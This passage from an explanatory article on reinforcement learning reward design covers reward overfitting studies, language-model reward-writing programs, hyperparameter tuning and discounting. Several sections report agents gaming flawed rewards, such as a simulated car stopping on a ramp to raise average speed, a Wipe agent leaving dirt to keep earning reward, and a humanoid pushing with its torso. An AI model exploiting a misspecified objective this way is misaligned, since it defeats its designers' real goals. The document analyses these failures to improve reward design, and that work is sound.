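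$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid r_1, D_1] > \mathbb{E}[M \mid r_2, D_1] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[M \mid r_1, D] < \mathbb{E}[M \mid r_2, D]$$

Here *M* is the task metric, measured on agents trained with each reward function, and *D* is a wider range of contexts. Suppose *r*₁ scores 90 with one algorithm and 10 with each of three others, while *r*₂ scores 70 with all four. A designer who tries only the first algorithm will choose *r*₁, although across all four algorithms it averages 30 and *r*₂ averages 70.

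The definition is about trained agents, so a reward function can be overfit even if it ranks every run correctly. Whether it is overfit also depends on what *D* includes. Overfitting doesn't matter to someone who trains one agent, deploys the finished policy and never uses the reward function again, but it becomes a problem if they change the algorithm or somebody copies the reward.

Overfitting can also mislead researchers who compare algorithms. Suppose a team adjusts the reward until its new algorithm works well, then removes one part of the algorithm to test whether it helps. If performance drops, the part may be useful, or the drop may occur because the reward was tuned to the complete algorithm.

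### 5,196 reward functions for one task

Booth and colleagues tested how common overfitting is by training Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They chose each function's four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1, and left out functions that obviously favoured staying at the water. For each function and setting, they trained ten agents for 2,000 runs. The score was the total number of steps without hunger during training.

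They varied the discount factor γ and the learning rate α, which is the share of each error that the agent corrects. For each setting, they ranked the reward functions by score, then compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation uses the same formula as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Settings compared | Rank correlation |
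|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 0.11 |

If we ignore ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the same reward function is better in both settings for 53.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Booth and colleagues then took the functions whose scores had changed the most and trained 1,000 new agents with each, to rule out luck. The differences persisted in all nine cases. The table shows three of these cases, with scores converted to the average number of steps without hunger in a 200-step run.

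| Reward function | Worse setting | Better setting |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 6 (γ = 0.99) | 47 (γ = 0.8) |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 5 (γ = 0.5) | 50 (γ = 0.99) |
| [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 14 (α = 0.25) | 39 (α = 0.05) |

The results in the first two rows probably have different causes. Under [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], the agent avoids the penalty only when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, so eating is a good policy at either discount factor, and the low score with γ = 0.99 must come from slow learning. Learning is probably slow because an agent that never eats has a discounted return of −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 when γ = 0.99 but only −5 when γ = 0.8. If the agent's estimates start near 0 and each correction covers 5% of the error, it needs much more experience with γ = 0.99 to learn how bad the bad actions are.

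In the second row, the discount factor changes which policy is best. Under [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], a hungry agent loses slightly more per step when it isn't thirsty than when it is. With γ = 0.5, staying hungry and thirsty forever is worth −0.05/0.5 = −0.1. If the agent drinks and then walks five steps to the food, it loses almost 0.2 on the way, and the meals are so far off that they add less than 0.02, so it does better by not drinking. Because the agent's goal has changed and it hasn't failed to learn, the comparisons between discount factors overstate how much the reward function needs to suit the learning algorithm. The third row is better evidence because the learning rate doesn't affect which policies are good.

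### How much of the disagreement is real?

The low correlations are partly due to chance. Ten agents per reward function give a rough estimate of its score, and errors in both sets of scores pull the correlation towards 0. Training all the agents twice with the same settings would show how high the correlation could be, but the experiment doesn't include this. Kendall's correlation also counts every pair equally, so a pair of reward functions with almost the same score matters as much as a pair with a tenfold difference.

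The score also mixes the speed of learning with the quality of the final policy. Suppose one agent learns nothing for 1,500 runs and then manages 100 steps without hunger in each of the last 500, for a total of 50,000. Another manages 50 such steps in each of the 2,000 runs, for a total of 100,000. The second agent scores twice as high, although a designer who cares only about the final policy would choose the first.

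Chance also affected which reward functions came first. Booth and colleagues tested whether the function that came first in one setting did better than the top three from another setting, again with 1,000 agents each. It did better in 16 of 18 comparisons. In the other two, the functions that had come first with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8 did worse than [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which had come first with γ = 0.99. Agents trained with this function averaged 49 steps without hunger per run with γ = 0.99, 54 with γ = 0.8 and 50 with γ = 0.5.

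That function is equivalent to the task reward, because multiplying [0, 0, 1, 1] by 0.55 and subtracting 0.05 gives these four numbers and leaves the ranking of policies the same. So among thousands of alternatives, a reward that simply states the goal worked well at all three discount factors. But it wasn't the best in every setting. With the higher learning rate, it averaged 27 steps, while [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] averaged 38.

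### The same rewards with four algorithms

Changing the algorithm made as much difference as changing a hyperparameter. Booth and colleagues compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks. Like Q-learning, DDQN estimates the return from each action, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy itself. Because neural networks are slow to train, testing all 5,196 functions with DDQN alone, the quickest of the three, would have taken about 112 days on the researchers' computer. They instead used 107 functions that people had written in the study described below, all of which expressed the goal correctly when food and water were close together.

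| Algorithms compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

PPO and A2C are the exception. Their rankings of the reward functions were weakly correlated, and the unshaped task reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], came first in both. Their similar design may not explain this, because DDQN and Q-learning are also closely related and their rankings showed no detectable correlation. The other five correlations are statistically indistinguishable from 0, but with only 107 functions, a weak relation could easily have gone unnoticed.

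The most extreme function was [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. With DDQN it scored 232,055 over 5,000 runs, or about 46 steps without hunger per run. With A2C it scored 107, so the agents almost never ate. When the researchers trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. DDQN still scored about nine times as high as A2C, but its average had dropped by 40%, which suggests that an average of ten agents can be unreliable.

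### Thirty experts with an hour each

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design reward functions, since real designers don't try thousands of them. Most were doctoral students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or taken a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and hyperparameters for Hungry Thirsty, and the designers of the ten best agents won a $10 bonus. The program plotted the task metric, the return and a map of where the agent spent its time.

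People tried an average of 4.1 reward functions, and only two kept to a single one. Nearly all (97%) shaped the reward, although no available algorithm needed it, and 83% chose numbers by how good each state seemed. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over a run.

The researchers calculated the best policy under each submitted reward function and compared it with the best policy under the task reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 functions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants had submitted a reward function that failed in some layouts. This is the study's most solid finding because it doesn't depend on any learning algorithm.

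The study's design may have made these failures harder to notice, because the program chose a new layout each time a participant trained a new agent. If an agent ate more after a participant changed the reward, the new reward could have been better, or the new layout could have put the food closer to the water. Four agents are too few to tell which, but people who adjust rewards for slow simulators or real robots often can't train more than that.

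Booth and colleagues also report that 15 (68%) of the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts had overfit their reward functions. The researchers retrained agents with every function each expert had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted an expert as overfitting if any rejected function beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 points with any of the three algorithms.

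This test is lenient because its threshold of 20,000 points over 5,000 runs amounts to only four extra steps without hunger per run. A participant who had tried four functions gave the researchers nine chances to find such a difference, and since each average covered only ten agents, some differences would exceed the threshold by luck. The test also doesn't check whether the submitted function was the best one with the participant's own algorithm, which is half of the formal definition. An alternative measure in the paper's appendix compares averages over all three algorithms and finds that 11 of 24 participants (46%) overfit. This measure is closer to the definition, and its result suggests that overfitting is common but doesn't show that most experts do it.

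In one of the clearest cases, a participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored about 138,000 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored about 1,000. Dividing the submitted numbers by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the rejected function, so the size of the numbers probably caused most of the drop in score, rather than the behavior they reward. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it makes the neural network's errors 100 times as large, much like raising the learning rate. Participants could choose this scale freely, and one explained their choice by saying they had heard that scale was important.

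### How drinking forever can pay

Besides overfitting, which wastes training time, trial and error can produce a reward function that gives the agent the wrong goal in some layouts. With one expert's reward function from an earlier section, [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], the agent earns more reward by staying at the water when the food is 15 steps away. The average reward per step shows why, and at what distance this starts to happen.

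An agent that stays at the water becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and then drinks, so it is thirsty on one step in eleven. It is always hungry. Its average reward per step is

$$\tfrac{10}{11}\times 0.3 + \tfrac{1}{11}\times(-1) \approx 0.18$$

The alternative is to walk to the food, eat until thirsty and walk back to drink, turning back early if thirst begins on the way. The table shows an average trip when the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid. The figures don't account for discounting or the end of the run.

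| State | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry only (walking out) | 6.5 | 0.3 | 1.95 |
| Neither (eating) | 3.5 | 1 | 3.49 |
| Thirsty only (after the last meal) | 0.4 | −0.35 | −0.14 |
| Hungry and thirsty (walking back) | 6.7 | −1 | −6.74 |

The agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty on only 39% of trips, so it averages few meals and many thirsty steps per trip. The total reward is about −1.4 over 17 steps, or −0.08 per step, which is clearly worse than staying at the water.

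The result depends on the distance between the food and the water. At three steps, the trips earn 0.32 per step, so the agent should make them. At five steps they earn 0.13, which is less than 0.18, and at sixteen they earn −0.25. A designer who saw only the three-step layout would have no reason to suspect a problem with the reward.

Changing the 0.3, which rewards the agent for being hungry, to 0 isn't enough. With food nine steps away, staying at the water would then earn −0.09 per step, still more than the −0.20 from the trips. Changing the −1 to 0 instead does work at this distance, because the trips then earn 0.31 and staying earns 0.27. One participant in the study noticed this problem in another reward function, and said that a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty punishes the agent for walking back to the water.

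People can notice the problem and still fail to avoid it. Another participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which gives that state 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.45 per step for staying, 0.62 for trips of three steps and 0.39 for trips of nine. This agrees with Booth and colleagues' exact check, in which the function worked for neighbouring corners and failed for opposite ones.

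All of this evidence comes from one small gridworld with four adjustable numbers and an agreed task metric. Most real reward functions have more parts, which leaves more room to overfit, and most real goals have no exact metric for detecting overfitting. The 53% and 68% figures are therefore poor estimates of how often designers go wrong elsewhere.

### Programs that do the trial and error

Trial and error is tedious, so researchers have begun to automate it. *Eureka* (2023) established a method for doing this with language models that later work followed. According to *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), Eureka has a language model write several reward functions as code, then trains an agent with each one. It keeps the best function and gives the model statistics on how each part of the reward changed during training. The model then writes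 improved versions, and the cycle repeats.

Language models did some parts of this job better than others. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that in 75% of the cases they examined where Eureka's revisions had made a reward worse, the model had changed only the weights of the reward's components. On one task, in which a robot hand turns an object, four successive versions of the reward scored 1.05, 0.90, 1.02 and 0.96.

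Their program, URDP, therefore splits the work. The language model proposes components, such as a reward for turning the object quickly. The program compares their code and discards near-duplicates to avoid training agents with them. It then sets the weights by *Bayesian optimisation*, a numerical method that uses the results so far to choose which values to try next. Each set of weights still needs its own training run.

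RF-Agent (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records every reward function it has tried. The record forms a tree in which each branch is a series of revisions. The program usually extends branches that have scored well, but sometimes tries neglected ones. The language model may revise a function by changing a component, adjusting the weights or borrowing from another successful function, or it may attempt something deliberately different.

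Lee and colleagues' program, RDA, adds a model that can process video. The model divides a written instruction into subtasks and uses video of the trained agent to rate how well it completed each one. In one test, a simulated humanoid had to push a package with its hands but learned to lean on it with its torso. The model described the mistake and rewrote the reward to give nothing for moving the package unless both hands were touching it.

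### Gains over human rewards

All three programs produced better reward functions than the ones specialists had written by hand for the benchmarks. URDP's agents succeeded in 68% of attempts on 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, compared with 46% for the human rewards and 47% for Eureka. On six tasks with a robot arm or mobile robot, URDP's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts, compared with 43% for the human rewards and 45% for Eureka. RDA's agents succeeded in 90% of attempts on 12 tabletop tasks, compared with 74% for the human rewards. On four harder humanoid tasks, they succeeded in 42%, compared with 8% for the human rewards.

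Some of the largest gains come from how the researchers average the results. For tasks without a success rate, Yang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues use a *human-normalised score*:

$$\frac{\text{program's score} - \text{sparse reward's score}}{\text{human reward's score} - \text{sparse reward's score}}$$

A normalised score of 1 means that the program's reward was as good as the human one. RF-Agent averaged 2.68 over seven tasks when it used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. But on the cabinet-opening task, the human reward scored 0.11 and the sparse reward 0.04. Normalising divides RF-Agent's gain over the sparse reward by this difference of 0.07, so its score of 0.79 becomes 10.7. Without this task, its average falls to 1.34. RF-Agent was within 17% of the human reward on four of the other six tasks and clearly beat it on the remaining two, which used robot hands.

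The comparison is also uneven because the two sides did different amounts of searching. Each program chose from many candidates, up to 512 for RF-Agent, and URDP and RF-Agent chose by the same measure that the researchers later reported. Each human reward was a single function, and its author may have stopped once it worked. On the other hand, the reinforcement learning algorithms kept the benchmarks' default hyperparameters, which the benchmark designers may well have chosen while using the human rewards.

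These gains require a great deal of computing. The table shows how many agents each program trained for a single task.

| Program | Training runs per task | How it picks the best reward | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| URDP | 32 to 58 on average | The benchmark's task score | PPO, and SAC on some tasks |
| RF-Agent | 80, or 512 on harder tasks | The benchmark's task score | PPO |
| RDA | 20, or 40 on humanoid tasks | A model's ratings of videos | SAC |

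The experts in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four reward functions in an hour. RDA's 20 runs on a tabletop task take a billion simulated steps in total, far too many for a real robot. Using fewer runs makes the result worse. When Lee and colleagues cut the number of reward functions per round from eight to one, the success rate on their two test tasks fell from 100% to 20%. URDP reaches its best rewards with about half as many training runs as Eureka. RF-Agent doesn't reduce the number of training runs, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation.

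### What the programs assume about the goal

Someone still has to define success. URDP and RF-Agent rely on a task score that the benchmark provides and search for a training reward that raises it. For example, URDP's score for pushing a chair is 1 if the chair ends close to the target without tilting much, and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't measure whether the robot pushes the chair gently or rams it. The search can raise the agent's score, but it can't correct a score that leaves something out.

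In Lee and colleagues' humanoid tests, Eureka's agents completed the tasks slightly more often than RDA's, but sometimes threw the package to the target instead of pushing it as instructed. On a scale from 0 to 1 for following the instruction, Eureka's agents averaged 0.47 and RDA's averaged 0.70. RDA's agent for the package task also reached full success early, when it was still using its torso and scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. Further revisions raised that score to 0.68 without changing the success rate, so the success rate alone would have given no reason to continue revising.

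RDA replaces the task score with a written instruction and a model's judgement of whether the agent followed it. This makes goals easier to state, but the judgement may be wrong. GPT-5 rated the videos during the search, and GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company, rated the final agents. If the two models tend to miss the same faults, the search would favour agents with those faults and the final ratings would be too high. Ratings by people would be a better test.

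None of the main results for these three programs shows how a finished reward function performs with another algorithm. Yang and colleagues used both PPO and SAC on one benchmark, but they report the program's overall performance, not how a reward found with PPO performed with SAC. Gao and colleagues retrained agents five times with each final reward, which guards against a lucky run, but they used the same algorithm each time.

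Such a search is at high risk of overfitting, as Booth and colleagues define it, because it picks the winner from up to 512 candidates in a single learning context. How often these searches overfit is unknown. The robots' tasks are very different from Hungry Thirsty, and a reward function that gives useful guidance at every step might help many algorithms. After a search with 512 training runs, training five more agents with a different algorithm would add only about 1% to the computation, and would show whether the program had found a good reward for the task or only for PPO.

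## Should the reward be settled before hyperparameters are tuned?

People search for good rewards and good hyperparameters in similar ways. They change a few numbers, train an agent and look at the result. The argument about which to do first is mostly about what must stay fixed during the search.

### Tuning needs a fixed score

To tune a hyperparameter, a designer has to compare agents by some score. *ULTHO* (2025), which proposes a lightweight tuning method, defines tuning as the search for settings that maximise the agent's expected return. Comparing returns works only while the reward function stays the same. If one agent earns 100 for reaching the goal and another earns 1,000, their returns can differ tenfold even if they behave identically.

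In *Model-free reinforcement learning with noisy actions for automated experimental control in optics* (Richtmann, Schmiesing and colleagues, 2024), an agent tilts two mirrors to steer a laser beam into an optical fibre. The reward had adjustable numbers for reaching the target power, for losing the beam and for the power at each step. Because changing these numbers also changed the return, the team compared reward functions by how often the agent reached the target after 10,000 to 40,000 training steps. Once they had fixed the reward, they used the return to compare algorithms and other settings.

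They settled the reward first, but only after training many agents. They tried nine combinations of the rewards for success and failure, at least five times each, for 100,000 steps per run. They used a simple simulation because this would have taken 52 days on the real mirrors, where a step takes about a second. Their reasons for choosing a number weren't always about the goal. They gave success a reward on the scale of 100 instead of 1,000 partly because the agent then learned sooner not to lose the beam, which takes time to recover.

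A changing reward also makes experiments hard to compare. If a team changes the algorithm and the reward together, a higher return could come from either. Judging both versions by the task metric helps, but the comparison can still be unfair if the reward was overfit to one of the algorithms.

### A better agent can exploit a faulty reward more

The other argument for settling the reward first is that a faulty reward can do more damage as the agent gets better at maximising it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and in the video game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network. With five of the rewards, larger networks did worse on the true objective, and with four of these five, performance dropped abruptly at a certain size.

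In one traffic simulation, the true objective was short journeys, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all cars. The agent controlled a car that had to join a highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Suppose ten cars on the highway drive at 30 metres per second, or at 25 if the agent's car merges. The average speed of all eleven cars is 25 if it merges and about 27 if it stands still, so stopping earns a higher reward even though the car's passengers never arrive. A designer who chose the network size by average speed would have picked the larger network.

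More capable agents don't always do more harm. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting and used the game's score as the true objective. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the score rose too. The experiments provide little evidence about tuning, because the researchers took most hyperparameters from existing code. One can reasonably infer from their results that better tuning makes exploitation worse, but they didn't test this directly.

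Luo and colleagues' 2026 study of the drawer-opening robot shows a related problem with a learned reward. Training made both success and opening the wrong drawer more common. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tries to fix a flawed reward afterwards by learning a correction to add to it, in pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations. But the researchers chose the hyperparameters for learning the correction with the help of runs from a policy trained on the true reward. A designer who has only the flawed reward doesn't have such a policy.

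### Searching for both together

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, argue that designers can't finish either job without the other. Here are some invented scores that show the problem:

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 60 | 50 |
| Reward B | 40 | 90 |

A designer who starts with the low learning rate chooses reward A. The high learning rate makes A worse, so the designer stops at a score of 60 and never finds the combination that scores 90.

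To see how often this happens, Dierkes and colleagues took several pairs of a hyperparameter and a reward weight and trained Lunar Lander agents with 100 values of each. The best weight on getting closer to the landing pad depended strongly on the hyperparameters, while the best weight on tilting hardly did. The best discount factor also varied a lot with the weight on distance. But the best learning rate barely changed with any of the reward weights, so it may not matter much whether the learning rate or the reward is set first.

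They then compared automatic searches on four simulated tasks: landing quickly in Lunar Lander, making a four-legged robot (Ant) or a humanoid robot walk as far as possible, and wiping dirt off a table with a robot arm (Wipe). The search method trains many agents briefly and gives longer training to those with the most promising settings. It chooses settings by the task metric, which the learning algorithm never receives. The table shows median results, where lower is better for Lunar Lander and higher is better for the other tasks.

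| Task and algorithm | No search | Reward weights only | Hyperparameters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

The joint search helped most on the humanoid, which walked 13% to 14% farther than with the better of the two separate searches. On Wipe, the joint search did 3% better than tuning only the hyperparameters. On Ant, tuning only the hyperparameters was slightly better with PPO, and there was no reliable difference with SAC. A version of the joint search that drew the reward weights at random did almost as well on Wipe and on the humanoid with SAC.

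The researchers repeated the searches using the average score minus its standard deviation as the metric, to favour consistent policies. With SAC on the humanoid, the variation between runs fell from 12% of the average to 1%, and the robot walked as far as before. On Wipe, the new metric didn't make the agent more consistent.

Each search used as much training as 133 full runs with PPO or 80 with SAC. The quickest took about 4 hours on a computing cluster, and the Wipe search took 120. The joint search had the same training budget as the separate ones, and with SAC it usually matched the better of them after about a third of its steps. A designer who has enough compute for a search therefore needs little extra to include the reward weights.

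However, when the experiment searched only hyperparameters, it used each benchmark's default reward weights, which nobody had derived from the task metric. The default weights for Wipe were faulty, because an agent could earn more by leaving some dirt and keeping the sponge on the table until time ran out than by cleaning the table quickly. So a joint search can beat tuning with default weights, but it's unknown whether it beats writing the reward carefully first and tuning afterwards.

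Booth and colleagues raise the same concern about automated methods that optimise the reward first and then hold it fixed while choosing, for example, the network architecture. They warn that this may work less well than searching for both together, because the best reward in their experiments varied with the algorithm and hyperparameters.

### The best reward for a limited agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto's work on the origin of rewards leads to a more fundamental objection. They treat the choice of reward as an optimisation problem of its own, often called the *optimal reward problem*. In the notation for overfitting, with *M* as the task metric and *D* as the learning context, it is to find

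$$r^*_D = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}[M \mid r, D]$$

The designer's objective is *M*, and the reward function is only a means of getting a high *M* from a particular agent.

Suppose the return under the task reward equals *M*, and the agent always finds the best policy for whatever reward it gets. Then no other reward can do better than the task reward, because the policy that maximises the task reward already has the highest possible *M*. A different reward can help only by making up for some limitation of the agent.

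For example, an agent that plans three steps ahead is eight steps from food. Under the task reward, all its plans are worth 0, so it has no reason to prefer any direction. A small reward for reaching a landmark two steps along the way gives it a reason to head toward the food. If the designer later switches to an agent that plans ten steps ahead, the landmark reward is no longer needed and may cause a detour when the new agent starts somewhere else.

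So a training reward that suits today's agent may limit a better agent. That is no reason to change *M*, because the formula makes sense only if *M* stays fixed while the designer searches for *r*.

### Does the dispute dissolve?

Most of the reward should be settled before hyperparameters are tuned, provided the task metric and task reward are separate from the training reward. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a kind of hyperparameter that helps the algorithm learn. Dierkes and colleagues search over training rewards while keeping the task metric fixed. In Lunar Lander and Wipe, they also keep the rewards for final success or failure fixed and adjust only the rewards that guide the agent during the task.

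Wolgast and Nieße (2025), in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, make the same separation for power grids. Their agents must run a grid as cheaply as possible without violating voltage limits or overloading lines. The researchers keep this problem fixed and search over 15 aspects of the training environment, including the reward, the agent's observations and the training data, while the algorithm and its hyperparameters stay the same.

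They score each design by the share of cases in which the agent breaks a limit, relative to a conventional solver, and by how much more its valid solutions cost than the best possible ones. Both measures are necessary because an agent that found valid solutions only in easy cases could still have a low average error. On five benchmark problems, the searched designs consistently beat one made by hand. The researchers warn that such designs may overfit the algorithm used in the search.

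Richtmann's team tuned the reward before other settings, Wolgast and Nieße tuned it with the hyperparameters fixed, and Dierkes and colleagues tuned everything at once. All three teams judged the results by a measure that didn't change with the reward.

A fixed metric also partly protects against a faulty training reward. On Wipe, tuning only the hyperparameters raised the score from 101 to 132, close to the maximum of 142, even though the default reward was faulty. An agent that exploited the reward would have wiped less dirt, so the search would have rejected the settings that produced it. In the traffic example, a search that chose the network size by journey time would also have rejected the larger network.

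This protection won't help if the agent keeps learning from the faulty reward after deployment, because a search can reject only policies that someone has tested. It also depends more on the metric, and a sensible-looking metric can be wrong. Suppose the metric is the average score minus the standard deviation, and one policy always scores 0 while another scores 10 in one run out of ten and 0 in the rest. The second policy never does worse than the first. But its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so its metric is −2, and the search would choose the first policy, which never succeeds. Anyone who uses this metric should check how it ranks policies when success is rare.

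Designers also learn what they want by watching agents. In the first test run of the laser experiment, Richtmann and colleagues had set the size of the movements so badly that the motors damaged the mirror mounts. They surely wanted the mounts intact all along, whether or not anyone had written that down. Knox's procedure for designing rewards allows for such discoveries by letting the designer return to an earlier step at any point.

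This is a good reason to revise a goal, but it doesn't justify revising the goal whenever training goes badly. Slow learning, unlike broken mounts, is usually evidence about the agent rather than the goal.

### The discount factor

The discount factor belongs on both sides, which is why Knox keeps one value for the problem and another for the algorithm.

A reward is discounted to a tenth of its value after ln 0.1 / ln γ steps. The table shows how long this takes at ten steps per second, and how much a 1,000-point crash penalty counts when the crash is a minute away.

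| Discount factor | Time until 10% is left | Present cost of the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds | 2.4 |
| 0.999 | 230 seconds | 549 |

With γ = 0.99, an immediate gain of 3 points therefore outweighs a certain crash a minute later. The effect also depends on step length. Doubling the rate to 20 steps per second while leaving γ at 0.99 shrinks the 23 seconds to 11.5. Keeping the same time horizon requires a γ of about 0.995.

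When tuning the discount factor γ, it is a mistake to score each agent by a return that uses its own γ. A robot that gets −1 per step and never reaches its goal has a return of −100 with γ = 0.99 and −10 with γ = 0.9. A tuning program would select 0.9, although the robot fails in both cases.

If the metric has no discounting or uses its own fixed discount factor, the tuning program can safely try low discount factors for the algorithm. The best settings that Dierkes and colleagues list for Wipe include a γ of 0.83, which reduces a reward to a tenth of its value after about 12 steps, in a task that lasts up to 500. (This γ is outside the search range printed in their paper, so one of the numbers may be a mistake.) An agent this short-sighted can probably still wipe a table well because it receives training reward as soon as it removes dirt.

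Tasks that never end are harder, because an undiscounted return can grow without limit. Knox points out that with discounting, which of two imperfect policies is better may depend on where the agent starts, and an agent that runs forever may never return to the states near its start. The average reward per step over a long run is often a better metric for these tasks, since it does not weight early steps more heavily.

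### Reward scale and clipping

The goal depends on the ratios between rewards, not their overall scale, so a designer can adjust the scale to suit the algorithm. But some common ways of making rewards easier to learn from also change the ratios.

The earlier crash penalty of −99,990 limits the acceptable risk to one crash in 10,000 drives when arriving earns 10 and staying parked earns 0. The table shows how this penalty changes when a program rescales or clips the rewards, assuming the car gets a reward only at the end of a drive.

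| Treatment | Arriving | Crashing | Highest acceptable crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −99,990 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Divide by 99,990 | 0.0001 | −1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Clip to between −100 and 100 | 10 | −100 | 1 in 11 |
| Clip to between −1 and 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 in 2 |

Dividing both rewards by the same number preserves the acceptable risk, but the reward for arriving becomes so small that a neural network's errors may obscure it. Clipping keeps both rewards large enough to learn from, but changes the goal.

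The designer can train policies on the clipped reward and then choose between them using the original reward. This requires a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a car crashes on fewer than one drive in 10,000, the designer needs about 30,000 test drives without a crash. Selection also can't help if every policy trained on the clipped reward is reckless.

Even harmless rescaling can affect learning. The SAC algorithm adds a bonus for varied actions, so if all other rewards become ten times as large and the bonus stays the same, the agent explores less. Dierkes and colleagues therefore searched for the scale of the reward weights separately from their ratios on Ant and the humanoid. They rescaled each proposed set of weights to the same total as the default weights, then multiplied them all by a separate scale factor. Ant's default weights are 1, 1 and 0.5, so a proposal of 4, 4 and 2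 would be rescaled to the defaults before that multiplication.

In the joint search with SAC, Ant walked 8,199 with a separate scale and 7,625 without one. On the humanoid, the difference was too small to be reliable. Keeping the scale separate is worthwhile in any case because it lets a designer change the scale without accidentally changing the goal.

### A protocol for designing and tuning

The following steps combine these methods. Nobody has tested the whole procedure against the alternatives.

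1. **Freeze the goal.** Write down the task metric, the task reward, the problem-side discount factor, any time limit that belongs to the task, and the situations in which runs start. Check them with comparisons and gambles before training anything.

2. **Fix the rules for comparing agents.** Decide how long to train and how many agents to train with each setting. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments, counts the length of training among the many decisions that an experimenter has to make. It can change the result. In the laser simulation, a success reward of 1,000 looked better than 100 after 30,000 steps, but worse before that.

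3. **Try the task reward first.** Train agents on it with standard hyperparameters. If they sometimes succeed, leave the reward alone and tune the hyperparameters, using the task metric to choose between them.

4. **Search for guidance only if necessary.** If the agents still don't learn, add a separate guidance reward. Search its weights together with the reward scale, the algorithm's discount factor and the other hyperparameters. Keep the ratios within the task reward fixed, and prefer guidance that can't change the best policy, such as potential-based shaping.

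5. **Hold some tests back.** The winner of a large search is partly lucky, so train it again with new random seeds. Dierkes and colleagues chose settings by the average of three training runs and then evaluated the winners with ten new ones. Also keep some environments and some human judgements out of the search. Wolgast and Nieße recommend making the test data as realistic as possible, even if other data is better for training. If other people will reuse the training reward, try it with another algorithm too.

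6. **Find the fault before changing anything.** If the final agent disappoints, compare one of its runs with a better run, perhaps by a person. 1Cademy's *Optimization Verification for Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions*, which draws on the book *Machine Learning Yearning*, gives a simple rule. If the better run has the higher return, improve the algorithm. If it doesn't, improve the reward function.

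With a separate metric, task reward and training reward, the comparison can locate the fault more precisely. Check them in this order:

| Does the better run score higher on this? | If not, revise |
|---|---|
| Task metric | The metric, and then the task reward |
| Return under the task reward | The task reward |
| Return under the training reward | The guidance, scale or clipping |
| All three | Nothing in the reward: work on the algorithm or its hyperparameters |

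The default reward for Wipe fails this test. Agents from the joint search wiped more dirt than those from the hyperparameter search (136 against 132) but had a lower return under the default reward (127 against 134).

7. **Reopen the goal only for reasons to do with the goal.** Good reasons include damage that nobody had thought of, a run that scores well but that people dislike, or a change in what the users want. Slow learning isn't one. After a change, score the saved policies again with the new metric, which is much cheaper than retraining them. An old policy may turn out to be good enough. If none is, go back to the third step, because guidance and hyperparameters that suited the old goal may not suit the new one.

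## How are goals turned into rewards for language models?

Language models can write and judge rewards for robots, and they can also be agents that learn from rewards. The prompt is the starting state, and each action adds a *token*, a word or part of a word, to the answer. The reward usually comes once, when the answer is complete.

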